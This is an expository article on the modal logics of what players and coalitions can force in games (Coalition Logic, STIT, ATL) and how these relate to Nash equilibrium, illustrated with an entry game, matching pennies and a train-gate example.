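# Logics of what players can force in games, and their relation to Nash equilibrium

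## What are games, strategies and Nash equilibria, and what is a logic of games for?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several parties make choices and the result depends on all of them. A logic of games is a formal language for describing such situations, with exact rules for when a sentence is true and which sentences can be proved. Many of these logics centre on what players can force. A player can force a result if they have a strategy that secures it whatever the others do. The central concept of game theory, however, is Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Both concepts involve strategies and outcomes but relate them differently, and a language that can express one may not be able to express the other.

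### Trees, tables and strategies

A game in extensive form is a tree. Play starts at the root, and at each position that does not end the game, an assigned player chooses a branch, which represents a move. Each endpoint has a number for every player, called a payoff, and players prefer higher payoffs.

An exercise in Tadelis's textbook *Game Theory: An Introduction* provides a small example to use throughout. A firm, the entrant, decides whether to enter an industry with one established firm, the incumbent. If it enters, the incumbent either fights with a price war or accommodates it. The entrant would most like to enter without a fight, and the incumbent would most like no entry at all. A price war is the worst result for both. These payoffs fit those preferences, with the entrant's number first: (0, 2) if the entrant stays out, (−1, −1) if it enters and the incumbent fights, and (1, 1)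 if it enters and the incumbent accommodates.

A pure strategy specifies a move for every situation in which the player might have to act, including situations that never arise. The incumbent in the entry game therefore has a strategy, "fight" or "accommodate", even when the entrant stays out. The number of pure strategies grows quickly in larger trees. A player who may have to act in three situations, with two, three and four moves available respectively, has 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 of them.

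One strategy for each player makes a strategy profile, and a profile fixes how the game ends. This allows a second description, the strategic form, which lists the strategies and gives the payoffs for every profile. With two players it is a table, and the entry game looks like this:

| | Incumbent: fight | Incumbent: accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: stay out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Entrant: enter** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

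The two cells in the upper row are the same because the incumbent never gets to act on its plan. Every tree has exactly one strategic form, as Tadelis points out, but different trees can share a table. If the incumbent had to settle on its policy without seeing whether the entrant had come in, the table would not change. The order of moves, and what each player knows when moving, drop out of it. (Where every player always knows all the earlier moves, as in the entry game, game theorists speak of perfect information.)

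### Nash equilibrium

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose book *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* founded the subject, had treated games with many players by asking which coalitions would form. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, a note of barely two pages, and then Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, assumed instead that each player acts alone. In an equilibrium each player's strategy is "optimal against those of the others". In symbols, let s be a profile, let uᵢ(s) be player i's payoff from it, and let (s₋ᵢ, t) be the profile that results when player i alone switches to strategy t. Then s is a Nash equilibrium if

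uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s₋ᵢ, t) for every player i and every strategy t of that player.

The entry game has four profiles to check.

- At (enter, accommodate) the entrant has 1 and would get 0 by staying out. The incumbent has 1 and would get −1 by fighting. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.
- At (stay out, fight) the entrant has 0 and would get −1 by entering. The incumbent has 2 whatever its plan. This is an equilibrium too.
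- At (enter, fight) either firm would do better by switching.
- At (stay out, accommodate) the entrant would do better by entering.

The equilibrium (stay out, fight) is odd because the entrant stays out to avoid a price war that the incumbent would not want to start after entry. The definition allows this because it requires only that each strategy be best against the other player's actual plan, and staying out is best against a plan to fight. Backward induction, which works from the end of the game tree to its root, rules out such threats.

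### Matching pennies and mixed strategies

Some games, such as matching pennies, have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin simultaneously. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

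In every cell, one player loses but would have won by turning over their own coin, so no cell is an equilibrium.

A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. Players facing mixed strategies compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability, so the sizes of the payoffs now matter as well as their order. Suppose player 2 shows heads with probability q. Player 1 then expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, player 1 does best to always show heads, but player 2's best reply is then to always show tails, which contradicts the assumption that q is above one half. A similar contradiction follows if q is below one half, so q must be one half in any equilibrium. By the same argument, player 1 must also show heads with probability one half. When both players do this, each expects 0 and neither can change that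 by switching strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, and it is the only one.

Against an opponent who mixes evenly, a player has no reason to prefer the even mix, since every other strategy does equally well. But mixing evenly leaves the opponent with nothing to exploit. Strass (2023), in *Normal-Form Games*, works through a penalty kick with the same structure, in which the keeper wants to match the kicker's side and the kicker wants to avoid a match. If the kicker shoots left two times in three, the keeper's best reply is always to jump left, and the kicker's expected payoff drops from 0 to −1/3.

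Nash also gave a test for mixed equilibria that needs only finitely many comparisons. A player's expected payoff from a mixed strategy is the weighted average of the payoffs from the pure strategies in it, so it can never exceed the best of those payoffs. A profile is therefore an equilibrium exactly when every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability is a best reply to the other players' strategies. By this test, the entry game has more equilibria than the table shows. If the incumbent plans to fight with probability f, entering gives the entrant 1 − 2f, so staying out is a best reply when f is at least one half. Since the incumbent gets 2 whatever its plan when nobody enters, every plan with f at least one half forms an equilibrium with "stay out".

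By Nash's theorem, every game with finitely many players, each with finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium in mixed strategies. A pure strategy counts as a mixed strategy that puts probability 1 on a single plan. The proof uses a fixed-point theorem from topology. Such a game may have no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies, or more than one equilibrium, as in the entry game.

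### Forcing and equilibrium side by side

A player can force a result if one of their strategies guarantees it whatever the other players do. A choice of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing only their own. In the table of the entry game, the entrant can force a result if every cell in some row has it. A single cell is an equilibrium if the entrant's payoff there is the highest in its column and the incumbent's is the highest in its row.

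The entrant can force a payoff of at least 0 by staying out. It cannot force 1, because entering could also give it −1. The incumbent can force at least 1 by accommodating, but cannot force 2. Each firm does better than this in one of the equilibria. The entrant gets 1 in (enter, accommodate), and the incumbent gets 2 in (stay out, fight). If both firms play the strategies that guarantee the most they can force, the result is (stay out, accommodate), which is not an equilibrium.

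Equilibrium also depends on the players' preferences. Suppose the incumbent came to enjoy price wars, so that fighting gave it 1 and accommodating −1. The tree and the outcomes each firm could bring about would stay the same, but (enter, accommodate) would no longer be an equilibrium. Van Benthem and Klein's *Logics for Analyzing Games* calls a game without its players' preferences a "game form". A language that describes only the game form cannot distinguish the two versions of the entry game, so it cannot define equilibrium.

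When two players have exactly opposed interests, so that their payoffs always sum to zero, Nash observed that the equilibria are the pairs of "good" strategies in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, those with the best guarantee. In matching pennies, for example, a player who mixes heads and tails evenly has an expected payoff of 0 whatever the opponent does, and no strategy guarantees more. The agreement in this game depends on mixing, since with pure strategies neither player can guarantee anything better than a loss.

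### What a logic consists of

Most of these logics are modal logics. A modality is an operator that turns one statement into another. For example, putting "necessarily" or "player 1 can force that" in front of a sentence gives a new sentence with its own truth conditions. The language of a modal logic is a set of formulas, built from basic statements with modalities and the connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if ... then). The logic's models are the structures that the formulas describe. The definition of truth specifies whether each formula is true at each point of a model.

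For games in extensive form the points of a model can be the positions of the tree. The model also records which moves lead from where to where, and at which positions each basic statement holds. Each player A then has two modalities:

- [moveₐ]φ is true at a position if φ is true at every position that A can move to from there;
- ⟨moveₐ⟩φ is true at a position if φ is true at one or more of the positions that A can move to.

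Van Benthem and Klein illustrate them with a tree of two moves. Player A goes left or right, and then player E does. E wins if the two have gone in different directions, and A wins if they have gone in the same one. Take the formula

[moveₐ]⟨moveₑ⟩winₑ.

We evaluate the formula from the inside out. The statement winₑ is true at two endpoints, left–right and right–left. E can reach the first if A has gone left and the second if A has gone right, so ⟨moveₑ⟩winₑ is true at both positions. These are the only positions A can move to, so the whole formula is true at the root. It means that E has a winning strategy, which is to do the opposite of what A did. The order of the modalities matters. If E had to move first, the corresponding formula ⟨moveₑ⟩[moveₐ]winₑ would be false, because A could always copy E's move.

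A formula is valid if it is true in all models, whatever the details of the game. Any formula of the form φ ∨ ¬φ is valid, and with the formula above in place of φ this piece of elementary logic becomes a fact about games. To deny that E has an answer to every move of A is to assert that A has a move to which E has no answer, so the valid formula is equivalent to

[moveₐ]⟨moveₑ⟩winₑ ∨ ⟨moveₐ⟩[moveₑ]¬winₑ.

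In a two-move game that exactly one player wins, one of the players therefore has a winning strategy. Van Benthem and Klein present this as the smallest case of a theorem, named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, that covers all finite win-or-lose games of perfect information.

There are infinitely many models, so nobody can establish validity by checking them one at a time. A proof system instead derives formulas from axioms by fixed rules. The weakest standard system, K, adds one axiom and one rule to propositional logic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* sets out with □ for the "every" modality. The axiom is □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ), which means that if every move leads to a position where φ implies ψ, and every move leads to φ, then every move leads to ψ. The rule is that if φ has been proved, □φ follows. A proof system is sound if everything it proves is valid,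 and complete if it proves everything that is valid. K is sound and complete for the class of all models of this kind. A complete axiomatisation in the full sense also needs axioms and rules that a machine can check, because otherwise one could declare every valid formula an axiom.

### Three tasks, and what they cost

Model checking means deciding whether a formula is true in a given game. An analyst can use it to find out whether a player has a winning strategy in a particular game tree, or whether a particular strategy profile is an equilibrium, provided the language has a formula for the question. Satisfiability checking means deciding whether a formula is true in at least one game. A designer who has specified what a voting rule or protocol should let each participant achieve can use it to find out whether such a rule or protocol can exist. It also settles validity, since a formula is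 valid exactly when its negation is not satisfiable. Proofs establish laws that hold in every game and show which assumptions each law needs.

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory an algorithm needs grows with the input size n. The input is the game and the formula in model checking, but only the formula in satisfiability. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps proportional to a fixed power of n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives membership in P as the formal criterion for a feasibly decidable problem. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE limits memory to a polynomial amount but allows exponential running time. EXPTIME allows time of the order of 2 to a power of n, and 2EXPTIME allows 2 raised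 to an exponential of that order. With n = 10, n² is 100, 2ⁿ is 1,024, and 2 to the power 2ⁿ has 309 digits.

Each of these classes includes the ones before it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. This sense of "complete" is unrelated to the completeness of a proof system. Because P is provably smaller than EXPTIME, an EXPTIME-complete problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. Some problems about games are complete for even larger classes. Alur, La Torre and Madhusudan, in *Playing Games with Boxes and Diamonds*, start from the known result that deciding who wins a two-player game on a finite graph is 2EXPTIME-complete when winning is defined by a formula of linear temporal logic, a language for describing endless runs.

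Non-elementary problems lie above 2EXPTIME, and no tower of exponentials of any fixed height bounds the time they take. An undecidable problem has no algorithm that always stops with the right answer. Van Benthem and Klein report that, for strategic games with more than two players, a logic is undecidable if it has a modality for each player i meaning "whatever player i does, given the choices of the others", which is the comparison that equilibrium requires. The logic remains decidable if its only modalities are for "whatever the others do, given player i's choice", the comparison used in forcing.

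## How can a logic say that players can force an outcome?

### Zermelo's theorem as a law of logic

In the tree of two moves where E wins by going the opposite way to A, excluded middle was enough to show that one of the players has a winning strategy. The same argument works for longer games. Suppose A and E take turns, A moves first, and exactly one of them wins at each endpoint. Then A has a winning strategy if this formula, with one modality for each move, is true at the root:

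⟨moveₐ⟩[moveₑ]⟨moveₐ⟩ … winₐ.

To negate the formula, we can push the negation inwards one modality at a time. If A has no move to a position with some property, then every move of A leads to a position without it, so ¬⟨moveₐ⟩ becomes [moveₐ]¬. In the same way, ¬[moveₑ] becomes ⟨moveₑ⟩¬. After finitely many steps the negation stands directly in front of winₐ, and ¬winₐ is equivalent to winₑ at the endpoints. The negated formula is therefore equivalent to

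[moveₐ]⟨moveₑ⟩[moveₐ] … winₑ,

which means that E has a winning strategy. By excluded middle, either the first formula or its negation is true. This is Zermelo's theorem: in every finite win-or-lose game of perfect information, one of the players has a winning strategy. Games in which some branches end early, or in which a player moves twice in a row, fit the pattern if we add dummy moves with a single option.

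The derivation needs all the conditions of the theorem. In an endless game, the negation would never reach an endpoint, and if draws were possible, ¬winₐ would not imply winₑ. In matching pennies, the moves are simultaneous, so there is no order in which to write the modalities.

The formula also gets longer as the game tree grows. Van Benthem and Klein point out that no single formula of this language means "A can win" in every finite game, which is one reason to have logics that describe forcing over many moves.

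### Powers instead of moves

For many purposes, only the results each player can force matter, not the moves themselves. Van Benthem and Klein compare two trees with endpoints marked p, q and r. In one tree, A moves first. Going left ends the game at p, and going right lets E choose between q and r. In the other, E moves first. If E goes left, A chooses between p and q, and if E goes right, A chooses between p and r.

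A has a move at the root only in the first tree, so a formula about moves can distinguish the two trees. But each player has the same powers in both. In the first tree, A can force p by going left, or restrict the result to q or r by going right. In the second, A can force p by always choosing it, or restrict the result to q or r by choosing q after left and r after right. A's other two strategies there guarantee only "p or q" and "p or r", which are weaker than p alone. E can restrict the result to p or q, or to p or r, in both trees. If we read A's choices as "and" and E's as "or", the two trees correspond to the two sides of the law that p ∧ (q ∨ r) is equivalent to (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r).

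Forcing does not obey all the usual laws for "necessarily". If φ and ψ are each necessary, then so is φ ∧ ψ. But a player who can force φ and can force ψ may not be able to force φ ∧ ψ, because forcing something means having a strategy for it, and φ and ψ may require different strategies. In the entry game, the entrant can force there to be no price war by staying out, and can force entry by entering. It cannot force entry without a price war, because that also depends on the incumbent.

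### Coalition Logic

Pauly (2001), in *Logic for Social Software*, developed a modal logic of such powers, called Coalition Logic, for groups as well as single players. It uses effectivity functions, which come from the theory of voting and other collective choices. An effectivity function E assigns to each coalition C a collection E(C) of sets of outcomes. For a game in strategic form, a set X belongs to E(C) if

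C has a joint strategy such that, whatever joint strategy the other players choose, the outcome is in X.

The order of the quantifiers matters. In matching pennies, each player has a winning reply to every strategy of the opponent, but no single strategy that wins against all of them. Pauly's definition requires a single strategy, so neither player can force a win.

The table of the entry game has three possible outcomes: "out", "war" and "peace". The smallest sets that each coalition can force are listed below. Each coalition can also force any set that contains one of its listed sets.

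- The entrant can force {out} and {war, peace}.
- The incumbent can force {out, war} and {out, peace}.
- The two firms together can force {out}, {war} and {peace}.
- The empty coalition can force only {out, war, peace}. It has no choices to make, so it can force only what happens in any case.

A model of Coalition Logic has many states. At each state the players play a game of one simultaneous move, and its outcomes are again states of the model. The formula [C]φ, for "C can force φ", has this truth clause:

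[C]φ is true at state s if the set of all states where φ is true belongs to E(C) at s.

Square brackets now express ability rather than "every move". Each modality covers one round of play, so [C][D]φ covers two rounds and means that C can bring about a state in which D can force φ.

Pauly also shows why the language needs coalitions and not just single players. In one game, two players have two strategies each, and the outcome is t if both choose their second strategy and s otherwise. In another game with the same players and strategies, the outcome is always s. In both games, each player can force s alone, and neither can force t alone. But the two players can force t together only in the first game, so the powers of individuals do not determine the powers of groups.

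### The axioms and what follows from them

In the axioms below, ⊤ is a formula that is always true, ⊥ is one that is always false, and N is the coalition of all players.

| Name | Axiom | Meaning in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Liveness | ¬[C]⊥ | Every joint strategy leads to some outcome, so no coalition can force the impossible. |
| Seriality | [C]⊤ | Every coalition has at least one joint strategy. |
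| Monotonicity | [C](φ ∧ ψ) → [C]φ | A strategy that secures φ and ψ secures φ. |
| Maximality | ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ | If φ is not ruled out from the start, some strategy profile leads to it, and all players together can choose that profile. |
| Superadditivity | ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), if C and D have no common member | Separate coalitions can carry out their strategies side by side. |

The system also contains all propositional tautologies and two rules. The first is modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ and φ → ψ. The second allows a formula inside [C] to be replaced with a provably equivalent one.

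Superadditivity is the axiom about cooperation. If C has a strategy that secures φ whatever the others do, and D has one that does the same for ψ, then C and D secure both φ and ψ by playing these strategies together. C and D must have no common member, because a player in both might have to follow two different strategies at once. If C = D were allowed, the axiom would become the conjunction law that failed for the entrant. That law does hold for the empty coalition, which has no common member even with itself, so [∅]φ and [∅]ψ yield [∅](φ ∧ ψ).

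*A Logic of Inability* (2026) notes that Coalition Logic keeps a counterpart of the rule of the system K, but not of its axiom. The rule has a counterpart because every coalition can force any valid formula. The axiom's counterpart would be [C](φ → ψ) → ([C]φ → [C]ψ), and the entrant is again a counterexample. It can force "if there is entry, there is peace" by staying out, and it can force entry, but it cannot force peace after entry.

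Two short proofs show how the axioms work together. Wang (2026), in *Beyond Ability*, gives both of them in terms of effectivity functions.

- **Larger coalitions keep the powers of smaller ones.** Suppose [C]φ is true and D includes C. By seriality, the members of D outside C can force ⊤. By superadditivity, D can then force φ ∧ ⊤, which is equivalent to φ.
- **Disjoint coalitions cannot force contradictory results.** Suppose [C]φ and [D]¬φ are both true, and C and D have no common member. By superadditivity, C ∪ D can force φ ∧ ¬φ, which is equivalent to ⊥. This contradicts liveness.

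The converse of the second law is not valid. If player 1 cannot force φ, player 2 may still be unable to force ¬φ. In matching pennies, neither player alone can force a match or a mismatch, though together they can force either. The converse does hold when two players take turns, and it is then the one-move form of Zermelo's theorem.

Superadditivity also has a consequence for games with turns. Suppose that, at some state, for each outcome the players can force together, some player can force it alone, possibly a different player for each outcome. Pauly shows that a single player can then force every possible outcome, just as when it is one player's turn to move in a tree. If one player could force outcome s and a different player could force another outcome t, then by superadditivity the two together could force an outcome that is both s and t, which is impossible.

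The number of players can matter even to a formula that does not mention them all. Pauly's example is

[1](p ∨ q) ∧ ¬[1]p ∧ ¬[1]q.

If player 1 is the only player, the formula is not satisfiable, because a lone player who can force "p or q" can force at least one of them by picking the outcome. With a second player it is satisfiable, as when the incumbent can force "out or peace" by accommodating but cannot force either one alone.

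### Completeness, and a theorem that needed correcting

Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, proved that the axioms are complete, meaning that they yield every formula valid in all games of this kind. The proof in the 2001 thesis covers a slightly wider class of games and constructs a model out of formulas. Each state is a largest possible set of formulas from which the system derives no contradiction. At a state s, a coalition C other than N can force a set X if s contains some formula [C]φ such that every state containing φ is in X. The powers of N then follow from those of the empty coalition. Pauly shows that each formula is true at exactly the states that contain it. If the system does not prove φ, some state contains ¬φ, so φ is not valid.

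Pauly also showed that satisfiability in Coalition Logic is PSPACE-complete, and attributed this complexity to players' ability to combine their strategies. Without that ability, the problem would be NP-complete. [C]φ and [D]ψ together imply [C ∪ D](φ ∧ ψ), so an algorithm has to check whether many combinations of formulas can be true together, and then repeat the check for the modalities inside them.

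The completeness proof constructs effectivity functions, not strategies. To get from these functions to strategies, Pauly relied on a representation theorem that the "playable" effectivity functions are exactly those that come from games in strategic form. A function is playable if it satisfies conditions corresponding to the five axioms. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions* (Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, 2013) showed that the theorem is false when there are infinitely many outcomes, because some playable functions then come from no game, although every game still gives a playable function.

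Their counterexample has one player, and its outcomes are the natural numbers. The player can force every infinite set but no finite set. The empty coalition can force a set if it leaves out only finitely many numbers. All the conditions hold. Superadditivity holds because an infinite set remains infinite after finitely many numbers are removed. But in a real game with one player, each strategy leads to one particular number, so the player could force the set containing only that number, which is finite.

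The mistake in Pauly's proof concerns the empty coalition. The proof constructs a game in which, for any set in E(C), the members of a coalition C can choose strategies that keep the outcome within that set. This works if C has at least one member, but the empty coalition has no strategies to choose, so nothing keeps the outcome within the sets in E(∅). The argument for the coalition of all players relies on the one for the empty coalition, so it fails too.

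Goranko and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding a condition: if all players together can force X, they can force some single outcome in X. They call playable functions with this property "truly playable" and prove that these are exactly the ones that come from games. The condition excludes leftover chance that no player controls. Alternatively, one can keep a function that violates the condition and add a player who settles which outcome occurs. Every non-empty coalition of the original players then keeps its powers.

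The axioms of Coalition Logic need no change, because the same formulas are valid in playable models and in truly playable ones. Coalition Logic has the finite model property, meaning that every satisfiable formula is true in some finite model. When there are only finitely many outcomes, every playable function is truly playable, so the effectivity functions in that finite model come from real games. No formula of Coalition Logic expresses the difference between the two classes of models, but Goranko and colleagues define richer languages that can express it.

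Ciardelli (2026), in *Inquisitive Action Logic*, solved a related problem about a more detailed record of powers, which lists the exact set of outcomes that each action leaves open and does not add the larger sets. In the entry game the entrant's list is {out} and {war, peace}. The set {out, war} is not on it, because neither of the entrant's actions leaves exactly those two outcomes open. For two or more players, such lists come from a real game if they meet three conditions:

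- each player has at least one set;
- every player's sets cover the same outcomes in total;
- if we pick one set from each player's list, the chosen sets always have an outcome in common.

Ciardelli's result covers single players. The corresponding problem for coalitions, which can overlap or contain one another, remains open.

### Ability as a possible action

The modality [C] combines two claims: that C has a strategy, and that this strategy secures the result. STIT logic, short for "sees to it that", has a separate modality for each. In a game of one simultaneous move, its formulas are true or false at strategy profiles, the cells of the table:

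- [C stit]φ is true at a profile if φ is true at every profile in which the members of C do the same as in this one;
- ◇φ is true if φ is true at some profile.

The first modality describes what C's present choice secures. Van Benthem and Klein's logic of strategic games has such a modality for single players, and they note its resemblance to STIT. To express an ability, we put ◇ in front, so ◇[C stit]φ means that C has a possible choice that secures φ.

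Over several rounds, STIT evaluates formulas at a moment together with one possible future course of events. An operator X, for "next", leads to the following moment on that course. To translate Coalition Logic into STIT, we leave basic statements and connectives alone and replace

[C]φ by ◇[C stit]Xφ′,

where φ′ is the translation of φ. The operator ◇ selects a profile, and with it a joint strategy for C. The modality [C stit] then covers everything the other players might do against that strategy, and X leads to the resulting state. This matches the truth clause of Coalition Logic step by step.

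The translation also shows why the conjunction law fails. Both ◇ and [C stit] are ordinary modalities, and [C stit]φ and [C stit]ψ together imply [C stit](φ ∧ ψ). The law fails because of ◇, since two things may each be possible without being possible together. Under STIT's principle of the independence of agents, any choice by one agent is compatible with any choice by another. Disjoint coalitions can therefore force together what each can force separately, as superadditivity requires.

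STIT can also describe what players actually do. At the profile (stay out, accommodate), the incumbent is seeing to it that there is no price war. At (stay out, fight), it is not doing so, although it could. In Coalition Logic, the incumbent has the same ability in both cases, and no formula expresses the difference.

### Weaker assumptions about players

*A minimal coalition logic* (Li and Ju, 2024) argues that the models of Coalition Logic depend on three assumptions that are too strong in general.

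**Seriality** means that every coalition always has an action it can take. This fails when a game of rock-paper-scissors is over, because the players have no moves left. Li and Ju accept that adding a special "do nothing" action deals with most such cases.

**Independence of agents.** Under this assumption, if two separate coalitions each have an available action, they can perform both actions at once. But if a room has one chair, either of two people can sit on it, but not both at once. In an example that Li and Ju take from Marek Sergot, two people can each walk through a doorway that is too narrow for both. Li and Ju reject the reply that people can always *try* to sit down simultaneously, because every action would then count as available and "they cannot both sit" would lose its meaning. Also, if two people both try to sit on one chair, more than one outcome may be possible, which conflicts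 with the third assumption.

**Determinism** is the assumption that the actions of all players together fix a single outcome. But if two players throw dice and the higher number wins, their actions do not settle who wins. The standard remedy is to treat nature as another player. Li and Ju find this reasonable for rain but strange in other cases. For example, when someone throws a vase out of a window and it breaks, it seems odd to say that nature must also have acted.

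Their minimal coalition logic drops all three assumptions. A coalition's action is now available if it is part of at least one combination of actions that all the players can perform together. "C can force φ" then means that C has an available action after which φ is true, whatever compatible actions the others take. This is a much weaker kind of power. In the room with one chair, person a can force "a is sitting" by sitting down, and person b can force "a is not sitting" by taking the chair. So the law that disjoint coalitions cannot force contradictory results fails, and so does superadditivity, which the proof of that law used.

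The minimal logic keeps liveness and the law that larger coalitions retain the powers of smaller ones. It also keeps a form of monotonicity: if ψ is bound to be true whenever φ is, then a coalition that can force φ can force ψ. Li and Ju prove that their system is complete. Adding three axioms gives back Coalition Logic, one for each assumption:

- [C]⊤ for seriality;
- superadditivity for the independence of agents;
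- [C](φ ∨ ψ) → ([C]φ ∨ [N]ψ) for determinism.

To see why the last axiom holds, suppose C has an action that secures "φ or ψ". If φ is true in every outcome the action allows, C can force φ. If not, ψ is true in at least one of those outcomes, and under determinism all the players together can select that outcome.

This match between axioms and assumptions holds for classes of games, but not always for a single game. *The Lattice of Coalition Logics Between MCL and CL* (Wang and Dou, 2026) warns that a game may satisfy the axiom for independence or for determinism while its actions violate the corresponding assumption. For example, a lone player might be able to choose x, choose y, or toss a coin between them. The coin toss violates determinism, but the axiom still holds because the player can also choose either result directly.

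Since each assumption can be kept or dropped, there are eight logics, ranging from Coalition Logic, which keeps all three assumptions, to minimal coalition logic, which keeps none. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) gives complete axiomatisations and describes where each assumption is reasonable. Independence, for example, suits situations where the players' actions do not interfere with each other. Some authors had already dropped one or more of the assumptions. According to *Seven kinds of equivalent models for generalized coalition logics* (2025), Sergot argued within the STIT tradition that neither independence nor determinism commonly holds.

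Wang and Dou show that, with two or more players, infinitely many further logics lie between the two ends. Some consist of the laws that two of the eight logics share. One such law is "either this instance of superadditivity holds, or the players will still have moves after the next step". It is provable if we add only superadditivity to the minimal logic, because the first half is then an axiom. It is also provable if we add only seriality, because players then always have moves. But it is not provable in the minimal logic alone, since in some games two actions conflict now and play may stop one step later. The laws common to the two stronger logics therefore form a further logic, and Wang and Dou prove that any set of axioms for it, even an infinite one, must contain formulas with modalities nested to unlimited depth.

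## How can it say what players can force over many moves?

Each modality of Coalition Logic covers one round of play, so no formula can express that players can eventually make something true or keep it true forever. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) has modalities for the whole future course of a game. Game Logic, which is older, builds long games out of short ones and has a modality for each game. Both use fixed points to describe play of unlimited length.

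### Concurrent game structures

The models of ATL are concurrent game structures, which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), define by four components:

- a finite set of players and a finite set of states;
- for each state, the basic statements that are true there;
- for each player at each state, one or more available moves;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every state and every combination of moves, one move per player.

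Play goes on for ever. A game that ends fits the definition if its final states lead only back to themselves.

In a turn-based structure, only one player has a choice at each state. Alur and colleagues give the example of a train and a railway gate controller.

| State | Who chooses | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| **away** | train | away (stays), waiting (asks to enter) |
| **waiting** | controller | cleared (request granted), away (refused), waiting (delayed) |
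| **cleared** | train | inside (enters), away (gives up) |
| **inside** | controller | inside (gate stays closed), away (gate reopens) |

The names of the states will also serve as basic statements, and "out" is true at the first three.

Two structures can allow the same sequences of states and still give the players different powers. Suppose that in every round player 1 sets a switch x to on or off while player 2 does the same with a switch y. Player 2 cannot force the switches to match, just as neither player can force a win in matching pennies. If player 2 also has the moves "copy x" and "do the opposite of x", the possible sequences of states stay the same, but player 2 can keep the switches equal forever by always copying x.

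A strategy maps each history, which is a finite sequence of states, to a move available at its last state. A memory-free strategy depends only on the current state. If each member of a coalition C follows a fixed strategy, the set of outcomes from a state q consists of all the runs, or infinite sequences of states, that can occur from q when the other players may choose any available moves.

### The formulas of ATL

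ATL has basic statements, the usual connectives and three kinds of modal formula for each coalition C. Each is true at a state q if C has a joint strategy whose outcomes from q all meet a condition:

- for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ ("next"), φ is true at the state after q;
- for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ("always"), φ is true at every state of the run, including q;
- for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(φ U ψ) ("until"), the run reaches a state where ψ is true, and φ is true at every state before it.

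The abbreviation ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ, for ⟨⟨C⟩⟩(⊤ U φ), means that C can make φ true sooner or later. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩Xφ has the same meaning as [C]φ in Coalition Logic. For the empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩Gφ means that φ stays true whatever anyone does. This formula is true at every state of the train example:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((out ∧ ¬cleared) → ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G out).

The formula means that whenever the train is outside without permission, the controller can keep it out. CTL, an older temporal logic, can express only what holds on all runs or on some run. The nearest CTL formula means that the train stays out on some run, perhaps only because it never tries to enter.

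Engineers used CTL to check a memory protocol called Gigamax for deadlocks. Their formula meant that a processor could always get access to memory if all the other components cooperated. If ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F replaces the CTL operator, the formula means that processor a can get access whatever the others do.

### What ATL* adds

In ATL, every temporal operator directly follows a coalition operator ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. ATL* lets a single ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ apply to any combination of temporal operators, so a formula can require one strategy to achieve several goals at once, or to achieve a goal under an assumption.

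For example, the train cannot force its way in from "away", because the controller can refuse every request. But perhaps the train can rely on a controller that does not refuse for ever. GFφ means that φ is true infinitely often, and this formula is true at "away":

⟨⟨train⟩⟩((GF waiting → GF cleared) → F inside).

The train's strategy is to request clearance whenever it is away and to enter as soon as it has clearance. If clearance never comes, the train is waiting infinitely often but never cleared, so the assumption is false and the train has nothing to achieve. The weaker assumption that the controller eventually answers every request would not be enough, because the controller could refuse each one and the train would go back and forth between "away" and "waiting".

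No ATL formula is equivalent to ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(GF request → GF grant). Alur and colleagues derive this from the single-player case, where ATL reduces to CTL and ATL* reduces to a stronger logic called CTL*. CTL is known to have no equivalent formula in that case.

Players may also need memory to achieve goals expressed in ATL*. Suppose a lone player at a junction can visit a place on the left or one on the right, and returns to the junction after each visit. The player can make F left ∧ F right true by going left first and right the next time. A memory-free strategy makes the same choice every time, so it reaches only one of the two places. In finite structures, finite memory is always enough for ATL* goals, and ATL goals require none.

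### Fixed points, and the algorithm by hand

When can a coalition keep φ true for ever? Exactly when φ is true now and the coalition can force a next state from which it can still keep φ true for ever. There is a similar law for reaching φ:

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩Gφ

⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨C⟩⟩X⟨⟨C⟩⟩Fφ

Both laws are circular. Let Pre(C, Z) be the set of states from which C can force the next state to be in Z. By the second law, the states where the train can get inside form a set Z with

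Z = {inside} ∪ Pre(train, Z).

The set of all four states solves this equation, since the next state is always one of the four. Yet the train cannot force entry from "away". In this solution, each state only passes the promise on to the next, and nobody ever has to keep it. The correct answer is the smallest solution, or least fixed point. For "always" it is the largest solution, or greatest fixed point, because there is no promise to keep and the coalition only has to avoid leaving the set. (The empty set always solves the equation for "always", but it is usually too small.)

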